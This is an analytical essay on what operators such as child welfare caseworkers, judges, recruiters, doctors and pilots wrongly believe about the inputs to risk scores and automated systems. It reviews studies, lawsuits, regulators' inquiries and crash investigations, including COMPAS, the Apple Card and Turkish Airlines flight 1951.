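Interviewers can suggest ideas to people by asking about them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) avoided this by studying what caseworkers said to each other. The caseworkers were in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, where small teams meet each morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county had just introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, built by a group led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who had also led the work on Allegheny's tool. As part of a randomised trial, only some teams could see the score. The county filmed 52 meetings, and transcripts of the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports.

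Teams with access to the score were supposed to discuss a report and reach a provisional decision before looking at the score. Like Allegheny's screeners, they made a game of guessing it first. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and learned that the score was 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had much history, was told that it did not, and stuck with 8.

The guesses show what the caseworkers thought the tool used. They expected high scores for families with long histories in the child welfare system, which was reasonable, but also for families in which parents had criminal records. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the tool did not use parents' criminal justice data, and participants mostly overlooked this distinction in the discussions. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a single charge of driving under the influence.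 The score might well have been low because the family had no other history, but the caseworker wrongly assumed that the tool had a record of the charge.

This belief came from the way the team began each discussion. Members looked up the family's child welfare history and the parents' court records, and called all of it "priors". By the time they opened the score, they had combined these records into a single picture of the family's past, and they assumed that the tool used the same information. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, had wondered whether their tool used more information than they had.

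*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers had 460 predictors to choose from. Ten of these concerned active court and child welfare cases for the people on the report, and five concerned earlier juvenile justice cases. The data therefore included some information about a parent's contact with the courts. But the predictors came from the state's child welfare and benefits systems, not from the criminal records that the teams looked up, so the belief that an adult's convictions raised the score still appears to be false.

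The 460 predictors on the Douglas County list were available to the model, but it does not use all of them. The developers fitted the model with the lasso, a method that gives many predictors a weight of exactly zero. In Allegheny, the same method kept 126 of 451 predictors.

With that reservation, a comparison of the two counties is instructive.

| Data | Allegheny County, version 2 | Douglas County |
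|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | No benefit records, but Medicaid payment for the birth | 218 of the 460 available predictors |
| Adults' criminal history | Time in the county jail | No adult criminal records |
| Current allegations | Broad categories | Left out |

Workers in Allegheny wrongly thought that their tool used benefit records, and workers in Douglas County wrongly thought that theirs used parents' criminal records. Each belief would have been more or less right in the other county. Both groups relied on a plausible general idea of what a child welfare score would contain, and they could not tell from the score itself where their own county's tool differed from that idea. The two tools came from much the same developers and scored the same kind of outcome on the same scale, but they used different inputs, so general knowledge of how risk scores work would not have helped the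 workers.

Douglas County gave its staff more training than Allegheny's workers remembered receiving. Everyone attended a three-hour session, where trainers explained that the scores came from historical child welfare and benefits data and did not reflect the current allegations. Some caseworkers correctly pointed out that the score could not account for an injury in the current report, or for a recent divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Others admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used. The training evidently did not prevent ignorance about the tool's inputs, as in these admissions, or false beliefs about them, as in the remarks about parents' criminal records.

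The training may also have introduced a small error. Eiermann and colleagues report that trainers told staff that the score did not use information about the current referral. Vaithianathan and colleagues limit that statement to the current allegations, and their list of predictors includes 26 that describe the current referral, mostly by counting the victims, other children, parents and alleged perpetrators named in it. If any of these kept a weight in the model, a caseworker who remembered the broader version could have wrongly believed that adding a person to the report could not change the score.

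The caseworkers also thought the tool was especially sensitive to parental alcohol abuse, allegations of sexual abuse and abuse of young children. Twice, teams agreed that a death in the family ought to produce a high score, and one caseworker said there was a problem with the tool if it did not. That caseworker was saying what the tool should do as much as what it does, so the remark shouldn't be counted as a belief about the inputs. Most of the caseworkers' theories came up when a team was trying to explain why the score conflicted with its decision.

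The false beliefs probably did limited damage, because the teams had made up their minds before they looked at the score and almost never changed them. A wrong idea about the inputs mostly gave a team a reason to dismiss a score that it was going to dismiss anyway. Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score altered the decision. They also found no statistically significant relationship between a report's score and whether the team investigated it (a coefficient of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04). The sample is small, and by a rough calculation those figures are compatible with a ten-point rise in the score doing anything from cutting the odds of an investigation by 60% to raising them by nearly 80%. But the transcripts also suggest that the scores had little influence.

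This could change once staff came to trust the tool. The recordings date from soon after its introduction, when caseworkers still treated the score as an experiment. A team that took a score of 5 seriously, and thought it already included a father's convictions for assault, would have less reason to weigh those convictions separately. No team does this in the transcripts, but these caseworkers already held the false belief and would only have to defer to the score a little more to make the same mistake as the loan officer.

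### Judges who are shown a risk score

Courts provide more operators to study but much less evidence about what they believe. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts about the scores they receive at pretrial hearings, where they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial or release him, with or without conditions. The scores estimate how likely the defendant is to fail to return to court or be arrested again. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours.

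The inputs of such tools vary, but they typically include the defendant's criminal history and social, family and community circumstances. Pretrial officers collect these through background checks and interviews. In all four courts, the developers had chosen the inputs in advance and used regression to weight them. Courts throughout New Jersey and Kentucky use a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which draws on items such as past convictions and uses no information from an interview with the defendant. A judge who assumes that the score reflects a defendant's job or family ties could therefore be right in one court and wrong in another. The caseworkers' assumptions about welfare and criminal records were likewise correct in only one of the two counties.

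It is unclear whether the judges knew any of this. Esthappan asked what they thought of the scores, when they found them useful, and how they and others used them. These questions suited a study of how judges justify their decisions, but a judge could answer them all without naming an input. Judges could ask pretrial officers, who explain technical points at the hearing when necessary, but they had little time. Court staff said hearings lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, and their most common answer was five minutes.

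The order of events in these hearings makes double counting easy. The pretrial officer presents a score that typically reflects the defendant's criminal history. The prosecutor then summarises the evidence against release, which may well include the same history, and the judge goes through the factors before ruling. A judge who did not realise that old convictions had already raised the score would treat the convictions and the score as separate reasons for detention. Esthappan found that judges cited scores selectively, to support punitive decisions that helped them cope with heavy caseloads, legal requirements and public scrutiny. A false belief about what the score contains does not mislead a judge who cites it only to defend a decision she has already made, but it might mislead one who cites the score because it seems to add something to the prosecutor's account.

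Surveys of judges have mostly measured attitudes, and a judge can agree with a score while being wrong about where it came from. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. Virginia judges receive a risk assessment when they sentence certain drug and property offenders, so that they can consider alternatives to prison for those at low risk. In a survey of these judges, a strong majority agreed in principle that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but opinions of the tool itself were sharply divided. One judge said he or she paid it very little attention and compared it to consulting psychics.

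Some of the Virginia judges, who had received almost no training in the assessment, were not fully aware that it was available. A judge who has barely noticed the tool is unlikely to hold detailed false beliefs about its inputs, and she cannot make a wrong decision by relying on it. The judges at risk are those who use the score regularly and have formed a view of what is in it, and a survey of attitudes does not identify them.

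Lawyers who argue about scores face a related problem. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025), one participant from the legal profession recalled that probation officers and other experts used to explain a prediction by pointing to a defendant's age, criminal history and age at first contact with the system. A defence attorney could question them about each of these. With only a number, the attorney has no witness to cross-examine, and the judge hears no exchange that might have revealed a mistaken assumption about the inputs.

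### Recruiters, lenders and other professions

Nobody appears to have published interviews, a survey or a quiz that checks what recruiters, HR managers, loan officers or underwriters believe about the inputs to the systems they use. Surveys that ask consumers what goes into a credit score are no substitute. Borrowers know mainly their own scores and whatever advice they have read, while a loan officer sees hundreds of applications and has probably had some training from the bank or the software's vendor. Loan officers may know more than borrowers, or they may confidently hold different false beliefs.

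Yu and Talwalkar come closest to a study across professions. They held 16 interviews about AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and they list "faulty beliefs" among the influences on whether people adopt a tool. But these beliefs concern what AI can do. One participant thought that people wrongly consider AI neutral, and another that doctors struggle to tell a good model from a bad one. Neither remark concerns beliefs about the data a model receives. Five of the 16 participants were primarily researchers, whom Yu and Talwalkar recruited because they had worked closely with practitioners, so some of the testimony is about other people's beliefs.

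The lack of evidence on recruiters and lenders probably has practical causes. Allegheny County let outsiders sit beside its staff, which Kawakami and colleagues describe as uncommon for a public agency, and it had also published a list of inputs. A bank or a vendor of recruitment software has commercial reasons to refuse to do either. The lack of evidence is no reason to think that their staff understand their systems better than screeners and caseworkers do. But they may not make the same mistakes, since a loan officer, for example, may work with a short list of inputs printed on the application form.

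### How common such errors are

Interviews and transcripts are good at showing how a false belief arises. A questionnaire might record that a Douglas County caseworker ticked "criminal records" on a list of inputs, but not that she had been reading the parents' court file a few minutes before. In Allegheny, the comparison with the tool's documentation suggests that people had learned an old version. The accounts of guessing games and office conversations suggest how that knowledge could have spread to people who had never used that version.

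Neither method can show how many operators hold such beliefs. Kawakami and colleagues added questions between their two visits, on topics including how workers learn about the tool, so three of the screeners answered only the original set. They also let people raise whatever inputs came to mind, so a worker who never mentioned welfare records may have thought the tool used them, known it did not, or never considered the matter. When the researchers write that "many workers" held a belief, readers cannot work out a proportion, because the researchers did not ask a fixed number of people about it.

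Thirteen workers are too few to estimate how common the belief is, even with a clean count. One of them said outright that allegations had no effect. If the thirteen had been a random sample of everyone who works with such tools, a standard 95% interval for the share who believed this would run from well under 1% to about 36%. They were not a random sample, and all worked in one office, where one persuasive colleague could have influenced several of them.

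The Douglas County transcripts cover more cases, but it is no easier to count how many people held a false belief. Eiermann and colleagues could tell speakers apart within a meeting, mainly by their clothes, but could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next. The teams drew on about 30 front-line staff and ten supervisors and managers, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues, so one talkative caseworker might account for several of the remarks about criminal records. A colleague who knew that the tool did not use those records may have seen no point in saying so when the team had already decided. People also guess aloud without believing what they say, and the transcripts do not show how firmly someone who said "probably" held the belief.

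The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues asked every participant the same question about an AI's inputs, but only after telling them the answer. Measuring how common false beliefs are in ordinary work would require asking a whole office without telling staff the answer first. A short questionnaire could list real inputs alongside plausible false ones and offer three answers: used, not used and don't know. Without "don't know", people who are unsure would guess, and their wrong guesses would look like false beliefs. Welfare benefits and criminal records would be good first items, since staff in two counties have already been wrong about one or the other.

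## Case records from courts, credit, hiring, hospitals and aviation

Until someone runs a questionnaire of that kind, people who argue about these errors will mostly cite cases such as lawsuits, regulators' inquiries and crash investigations. Investigators often have powers that interviewers lack, so case records can give more detail than fieldwork about what a system used. They usually provide much weaker evidence of what the operator believed. In some of the best-known cases, researchers, journalists or customers were mistaken, rather than operators. In others, someone inferred the operator's belief afterwards from a manual or a screen.

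### COMPAS: 137 questions, 26 items or six inputs

American courts and corrections agencies use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a person will offend again. It produces one score from 1 to 10 for any offence and another for violent offences. In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in *Science Advances*, people with no training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Criminal Legal News reported that the participants had seven facts about each defendant and were right 67% of the time, while COMPAS used "137 data points" and was right 65% of the time.

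Northpointe, which sells COMPAS and trades as equivant, called the figure of 137 false. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items are "needs factors", which belong to a separate needs assessment. It says the risk assessment "has six inputs only" but does not list them.

Rudin, Wang and Coker also wrote in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that COMPAS was based on up to 137 variables. After Northpointe criticised them for this, they accepted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the violence score depends on at most 26 of those variables. Northpointe's documentation shows which questionnaire items feed each of five subscales, and which subscales feed each score.

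| Subscale | Items | Score for any offence | Score for violent offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | Used | Not used |
| History of noncompliance | 5 | Not used | Used |
| History of violence | 9 | Not used | Used |
| Vocational and educational | 12 | Used | Used |
| Substance abuse | 10 | Used | Not used |

Of the questionnaire's 137 items, about 26 can affect either score. Each formula combines three subscales with the defendant's current age and age at first arrest, which makes five terms. The two sides' numbers still don't match exactly, since five terms is one short of six, but most of the disagreement is about whether to count all the items, the items used for a score, or the terms in its formula. The 26 answers are inputs in the ordinary sense, but the documentation doesn't explain how they combine, so some may have no effect.

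The false belief about 137 inputs is well documented among researchers and their readers rather than operators, but an operator could easily make the same mistake after seeing the questionnaire. One question is whether the person's mother was ever arrested, and it does not appear to belong to any of the five subscales. A judge who thought the answer raised the risk score might give the score less weight because of an unfairness it didn't have. A judge could also confuse the two scores and assume that a drug problem had raised the one for violence. Rudin and colleagues report that officials in Broward County, Florida, used a score intended for parole to decide on pretrial release, so operators do sometimes mix up the company's scores.

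A second dispute concerned age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as an equation, which in ordinary notation is

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocational and educational) + w₅(history of noncompliance).

If this is right, an extra year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount at 20 as at 50. Rudin and colleagues tested this with records from Broward County. The lowest possible score at any age should belong to someone with no criminal history before the current arrest. Those lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. The researchers estimated that each year lowers the raw violence score by 0.205 up to the age of about 22, 0.070 from there to about 35, 0.040 to about 48, and 0.026 after that. On these estimates, a year lowers the score nearly eight times as much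 at 20 as at 50.

Rudin and colleagues fitted the curve to only 92 people, and had to assume that these people also had the lowest possible values on the questions whose answers the researchers couldn't see. Northpointe's reply makes the result more credible, because its representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, didn't insist that the age effect was linear. They objected that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a complete technical one, and that transformations of variables were beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation, and that practitioners might well read it as one.

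Practitioners are the operators here, so this part of the dispute bears most directly on oversight. A probation officer who relied on the equation would know that youth raises the score but would misjudge how much of the score to attribute to youth, especially for a defendant of 19 or 20. That belief is inferred from the guide, and neither side produced an officer or judge who held it.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the Broward County scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score even when criminal history and sex were the same. Its model put defendants into three broad age bands and ignored age differences within each band. Because age and race are correlated in these data, such a model can attribute an effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the age effect and found that adding race hardly improved a prediction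 of what remained. For the general score, adding race reduced a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562.

They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. This conclusion is tentative because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. The finding also doesn't mean that Black and white defendants get the same scores on average.

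Their analysis also raised doubts about the seemingly safer assumption that a reoffending score depends heavily on criminal history. After they removed the effect of age, the criminal history data explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in scores. A judge who disregarded a long record because she thought the score already accounted for it might therefore give it too little weight. But Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer, so it is too early to say that judges who expect criminal history to matter are wrong.

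In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS. The court treated the score as advisory and required reports containing it to carry a warning that the developer, Northpointe, keeps the weighting of factors secret. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, quoted by Rudin and colleagues, observed that this leaves the judge understanding the calculation no better than the defence does. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and scoring logic. Both may be true, since an agency can hold documents that never reach the courtroom. Either way, the court record shows that judges lacked information about the inputs, but not that they held false beliefs about them.

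### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, described a similar gap in his own household. Many people concluded that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, discriminated against women. Those who complained believed that the bank's inputs included both an applicant's sex and the finances a married couple share.

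The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The Department examined the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. The bank did not use sex in its decisions. Other inputs could still have acted as proxies for sex, but the Department also looked for worse results for women than for men with similar credit profiles and found no evidence of them.

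The belief about shared finances was more clearly mistaken. Many people who complained thought that spouses who shared cards and accounts should get the same terms. The bank assessed each applicant individually, using information such as income, debts, credit score and missed payments. Spouses who spend from the same account and file joint tax returns can still have very different credit files, for example because one is the account holder and the other only an authorised user. Some complainants may have meant that the bank ought to treat spouses alike. Listing the bank's inputs wouldn't refute that, because it is a view about fairness.

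These were customers' beliefs. The evidence about staff is slight and comes mainly from Hansson, who wrote that a customer service representative could not explain the decision but assured him that it was not discrimination, just the algorithm. If his account is accurate, the representative ruled out discrimination without knowing the reasons for the limit. The denial was consistent with the Department's later findings, so it doesn't count as a false belief. The Department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had left customers with no good explanation to compare with their own.

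The case is often cited as an example of a biased algorithm, and sometimes as proof that the public misunderstands credit scoring. It shows how much a proper check on a belief about inputs can require, since the Department needed a regulator's access to the bank's files and more than a year to answer the question Hansson had raised in a tweet. It doesn't show whether the bank's own underwriters understood the model.

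### Hiring software and the data it collects

It is not yet established what data the hiring software in *Kistler v. Eightfold* used. Eightfold AI sells software that gives job applicants a Match Score from 0 to 5 for employers including Microsoft and PayPal. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) allege that the company gathers data that applicants never put in their applications, such as social media profiles, location data, and records of internet and device activity. They argue that the scores are therefore consumer reports, like credit reports, and that applicants have a legal right to see and correct them.

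Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and did not get an interview. The complaint describes what Eightfold collected about her specifically on "information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes is true but can't yet prove. The complaint does not identify any outside data that lowered her score.

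Eightfold denies the central allegation. LegalReader reports that its spokesperson, Kurt Foeller, told Reuters that the platform uses data that candidates have shared or customers have provided, and said, "We do not scrape social media and the like". The company maintained in a court filing, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), that it sells software and does not compile dossiers from third-party sources.

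The plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy confirms that the platform takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. But a policy on collecting data does not establish which data the score uses. The complaint also confuses training data with inputs by listing the data used to train the AI among the "inputs" that Eightfold evaluates, and by emphasizing the company's claim that its platform learns from more than 1.5 billion data points.

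The complaint's best evidence about the score itself is a description by one of Eightfold's engineers. A language model first compares the job with the applicant's profile. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the similarity between the hiring company and the applicant's past employers. It also compares the applicant with the hiring manager and with people who have done the job well. A final model combines these features into a prediction, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. The description doesn't mention location or browsing. But a recruiter who thought the score only compared a résumé with a job advertisement would still be wrong, because it also depends on who the hiring manager is.

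Whether any recruiter believes this is unknown. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips warned that many employers "may not fully understand" how much external data their recruitment tools pull in, but that is a lawyer's guess, and it describes ignorance rather than a false belief. This case therefore requires two inferences, that recruiters hold the belief and that it is false, because neither is on record.

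The plaintiffs filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March, according to AI CERTs. In July the company asked the judge to dismiss the claims under the federal Act. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October. FindLaw reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a 2024 guidance document on scores used in hiring, issued by the federal consumer protection bureau, that would have supported the plaintiffs. If the case goes ahead, the exchange of evidence could establish which data go into the score, but the inputs may stay in dispute if the judge dismisses the case because the Act doesn't cover companies like Eightfold.

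Outsiders can test a product without waiting for a court case, as the campaign group Privacy International did in January and February 2026. For its report *Humanless Resources*, two staff members applied repeatedly for jobs the group had created on free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Each candidate applied first with a plain CV they had written themselves, then with one that ChatGPT had written from their job history and the advertisement.

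Talenteria's scores for the same plain CV and the same legal job ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With the cut-off of 6 that the testers later set, some copies of the CV would have passed and others failed. The versions ChatGPT wrote scored higher on both platforms, even though they omitted the names of employers and universities and contained unfilled blanks. Its version of the technologist's CV had a placeholder in square brackets instead of a degree.

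Privacy International reports a gap of up to 3.67 points between the two kinds of CV on Talenteria, but random variation inflates this figure because it compares the best ChatGPT score with the worst plain CV score. The technologist's results are more convincing because the plain CV never scored above 3.3 and ChatGPT's never scored below 4.4, so variation between identical applications can't explain the difference. The cause is less certain because the two CVs differed in many ways. Privacy International suggests keyword matching, and Talenteria (2026) gave much the same explanation in its reply. It said that a CV tailored to the advertisement contains more of its terms and may look like a better match, which is not the same as deliberately favouring text written by AI.

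If that is right, a recruiter who took the score to measure experience would be partly wrong, because some of it measures wording. The platforms' written summaries could encourage the mistake. One Talenteria summary gave only years and kinds of experience as the reasons for a legal officer's score of 7 out of 10. According to the summary, the candidate had less than three years of experience and needed seven for a higher score. On Manatal, when the testers added a requirement for one of the United Nations' official languages, the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. A recruiter who saw the increase might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the system had found evidence of a language skill.

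No recruiters took part in these tests, so the tests show how opaque the scores are, but recruiters' beliefs can only be inferred. Talenteria says it has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, and from broad default criteria such as "skills" to specific requirements taken from each job description. Recruiters can now replace the score with their own. Manatal did not reply. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and some releases change the scoring. A recruiter may therefore have only a few weeks to learn of a change, whereas the Allegheny screeners had more than two years to learn that their tool had stopped using benefit records.

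### A sepsis score that follows the doctor's suspicions

Many American hospitals have used a model built by Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that must be treated quickly. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record throughout the stay. Much of that record exists because a doctor was already worried. Doctors order a blood culture or a lactate test, or start antibiotics, when they suspect a serious infection. When the score uses these entries, it partly reflects what the doctor already suspected.

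Kamran and colleagues measured how much this could matter in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They measured accuracy as the probability that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Its accuracy fell to 0.47 when they left out predictions made after clinicians had given antibiotics or fluids, or had ordered a blood culture or lactate test.

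The fall does not prove that the model only copied the doctors. Patients get sicker as sepsis develops, so their vital signs might raise the score at about the same time as they prompt the doctor to act. Leaving out the later predictions removes those based on the clearest symptoms as well as those based on the doctor's orders. A test that deleted only the orders from the model's inputs would separate the two effects. Either way, the score gave the doctor little information before she acted.

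Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, orders the tests and starts antibiotics, and an alert appears an hour later. If she thinks the model looks only at the patient's condition, she will take the alert as independent support for her diagnosis and so count her own suspicion twice. She may then stop looking for another explanation of the fever. Kamran and colleagues studied scores and records and did not ask doctors what inputs they thought the model used, so her false belief is an inference. A doctor who understood the inputs perfectly could have made the same mistake, as the radiologists apparently did.

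The 0.47 accuracy figure applies to the version Michigan was using at the time. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing its inputs and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, as Casey Ross reported for the health news site STAT. The figure, and any belief about which orders the model uses, may therefore not hold at a hospital that has installed the later version.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

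The clearest example of the mechanism involves no machine learning. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, one for each side of the cockpit. When the aircraft was at about 1,950 feet, the left altimeter read minus 8 feet.

The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height readings from the left altimeter and cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The right-hand autopilot was in use, and it relied on the right altimeter, which was working normally. It kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose, and the aircraft steadily lost speed. A warning that the aircraft was about to stall came at roughly 460 feet, too low for the crew to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the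 cockpit.

The crew knew something was wrong with the left altimeter. Its false reading had set off landing gear warnings earlier in the approach, and the captain had remarked on it. But they apparently did not know that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right-hand autopilot, so the crew could naturally have assumed that all the automation was taking its height from the right. Sidney Dekker, who studied the human factors for the Dutch Safety Board, concluded that Boeing's documentation and the pilots' training would have led them to believe they were protected from a fault on the left.

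That belief is also an inference, because the pilots died and could not be asked. It is better supported than the inference about recruiters or doctors, since Dekker could compare the manuals' description of the aircraft with how it worked, and the recorders preserved what the crew said and did. It also fits their behaviour, as they left the autothrottle on after noticing the faulty reading. But a crew who didn't know where the autothrottle got its height might have done the same, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the pilots had a false belief or just didn't know.

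The crash had other causes besides the altimeter and the belief. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the aircraft joined its final descent late and from above. The pilots needed to lose height and speed, so for a while they would have expected the engines to be idle. They were also still working through their landing checklist, and none of them noticed in time that the aircraft had slowed below the speed they had selected.

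The case is easier to analyse than the others because the input is a single number, its true value is known, and the recorders show how the autothrottle responded to it. The evidence is less clear for a lending model with hundreds of inputs, but the error here has the same structure as that of the loan officer who never checked the record of missed payments. An operator who finds a faulty input needs to know which parts of the system depend on it.

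### How these cases came to light

Each of these cases became known for a reason that has little to do with how common the error is. COMPAS drew attention because ProPublica obtained and published thousands of Florida records that other researchers could reuse. Sarah Desmarais, commenting on the work of Rudin and colleagues, thinks COMPAS gets too much attention, given its obvious flaws and the many alternatives without them. Hansson had a large audience. Privacy International could test Manatal and Talenteria because both offered free trials, and the Michigan researchers had access to their own hospital's records. Officials routinely investigate air crashes but not bad loans.

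Most of the cases also began with harm or a complaint, so they leave out the times when the same error did no damage. The aircraft used for Flight 1951 had shown the same altimeter fault on two of its previous eight flights and had landed safely both times. If those crews misunderstood the autothrottle in the same way, the mistake did no harm. Suppose a thousand operators hold a false belief, ten of them meet a situation in which it matters, and one of those ten situations reaches a court or a newspaper. The public record would look the same if only ten operators held the belief, all of them met such a situation, and one was reported. A single known case therefore can't be used to estimate how common the belief is.

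Errors that favour the person being assessed, or that lead the operator to agree with the system, will seldom produce a lawsuit. If a loan officer approves a man who has just lost his job, neither the man nor the bank has reason to complain. If the man later defaults, the bank will record a bad loan, not a misunderstanding of the system's inputs. Cases therefore over-represent harmful and visible errors and under-represent less noticeable ones, though nobody knows by how much.

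Hindsight can also mislead investigators. When they know that a decision went wrong, they look for a belief that explains it, and they may settle on a false belief about inputs when the cause was haste, fatigue or deference to a machine. Dekker's reconstruction is persuasive because he could point to particular manuals and training that would have produced the belief in any crew. The sepsis alert and Match Score cases lack such evidence, so for now they are better read as descriptions of a risk than as examples of the error.

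A false belief is much easier to establish if the operator wrote it down before anyone knew how the case would turn out. If an Allegheny supervisor explains an override by writing that the score is high because of the family's food stamps, the belief, the date and the version of the tool are on file.

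## Override records: do people catch scores built on bad inputs?

The main studies of Allegheny's overrides compare the score on the screen with what the worker did next, and do not use the reasons that supervisors write down. Researchers can tell from this kind of log that a supervisor sent a family with a score of 5 for investigation, but not whether she thought the score was wrong, thought it left out what the caller said, or never looked at it.

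Pressure on operators also affects override records. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. They are unlikely to have changed their minds about the algorithm twice so quickly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge.

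Logs can still show whether operators respond to information that the score lacks. A software fault let researchers test this with Allegheny's screeners. If the screeners had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct scores were.

### A fault that turned histories into zeros

When a screener ran the Allegheny tool, it queried the county's databases for counts and yes-or-no indicators. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier referrals could get a score as if it had none. The underlying records were correct, and screeners could open them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool was introduced, and that screeners did not know about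 it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compares workers' decisions up to December 2017 with both the displayed scores and scores recalculated from corrected inputs. It covers 11,802 referrals, excluding those that had no score or gave the worker no choice. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the corrected ones. The corrected scores are approximate because some case details, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, had changed by the time of the recalculation.

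Workers' decisions depended on more than the displayed score. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken flags, the gap between correct and mistaken flags was larger than nine points. Below the top of the scale, workers treated scores that were too high much like correct ones.

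The results of later investigations suggest that the workers were right to worry about families whose scores were too low. When such a family had a displayed score of 11 to 15 and was investigated, the county accepted it for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other families in that range. The investigators had not seen the score, but they may have known the same family history as the screeners, so their judgement may not have been fully independent.

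Among referrals whose corrected score called for a flag, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is surprising because the tool did affect decisions in general. Workers investigated 58% of the referrals that would have earned a flag before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards. If the flag caused that increase, workers should have investigated a smaller share of the referrals that wrongly went without one. A possible explanation is that the fault affected families with long histories more, because they had the most records for it to turn into zeros. A long history would have worried the screener whatever the score.

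The pattern can also appear when no one has noticed an error. Suppose two families are both shown with a score of 12, but one has six earlier referrals that the tool counted as zero. A screener who reads both files and ignores the score will investigate the family with the referrals more readily. The log will then look as if she corrected the tool's mistake, even though she never detected it.

### Experience and the weight of the score

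De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned to make these decisions before the scoring tool was introduced. They wondered whether workers hired later would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova used 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018 to compare senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool and 300 after it, with junior screeners hired later and temporary staff. At the same displayed score, workers were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct. The difference fell to 16 points after controlling for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 after also controlling for the allegations and the people on the referral. The researchers did not control for the family's full history, so the remaining 12 points may be the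 effect of reading it. With the same controls, workers were only about 4 points less likely to investigate if the score was too high than if it was correct.

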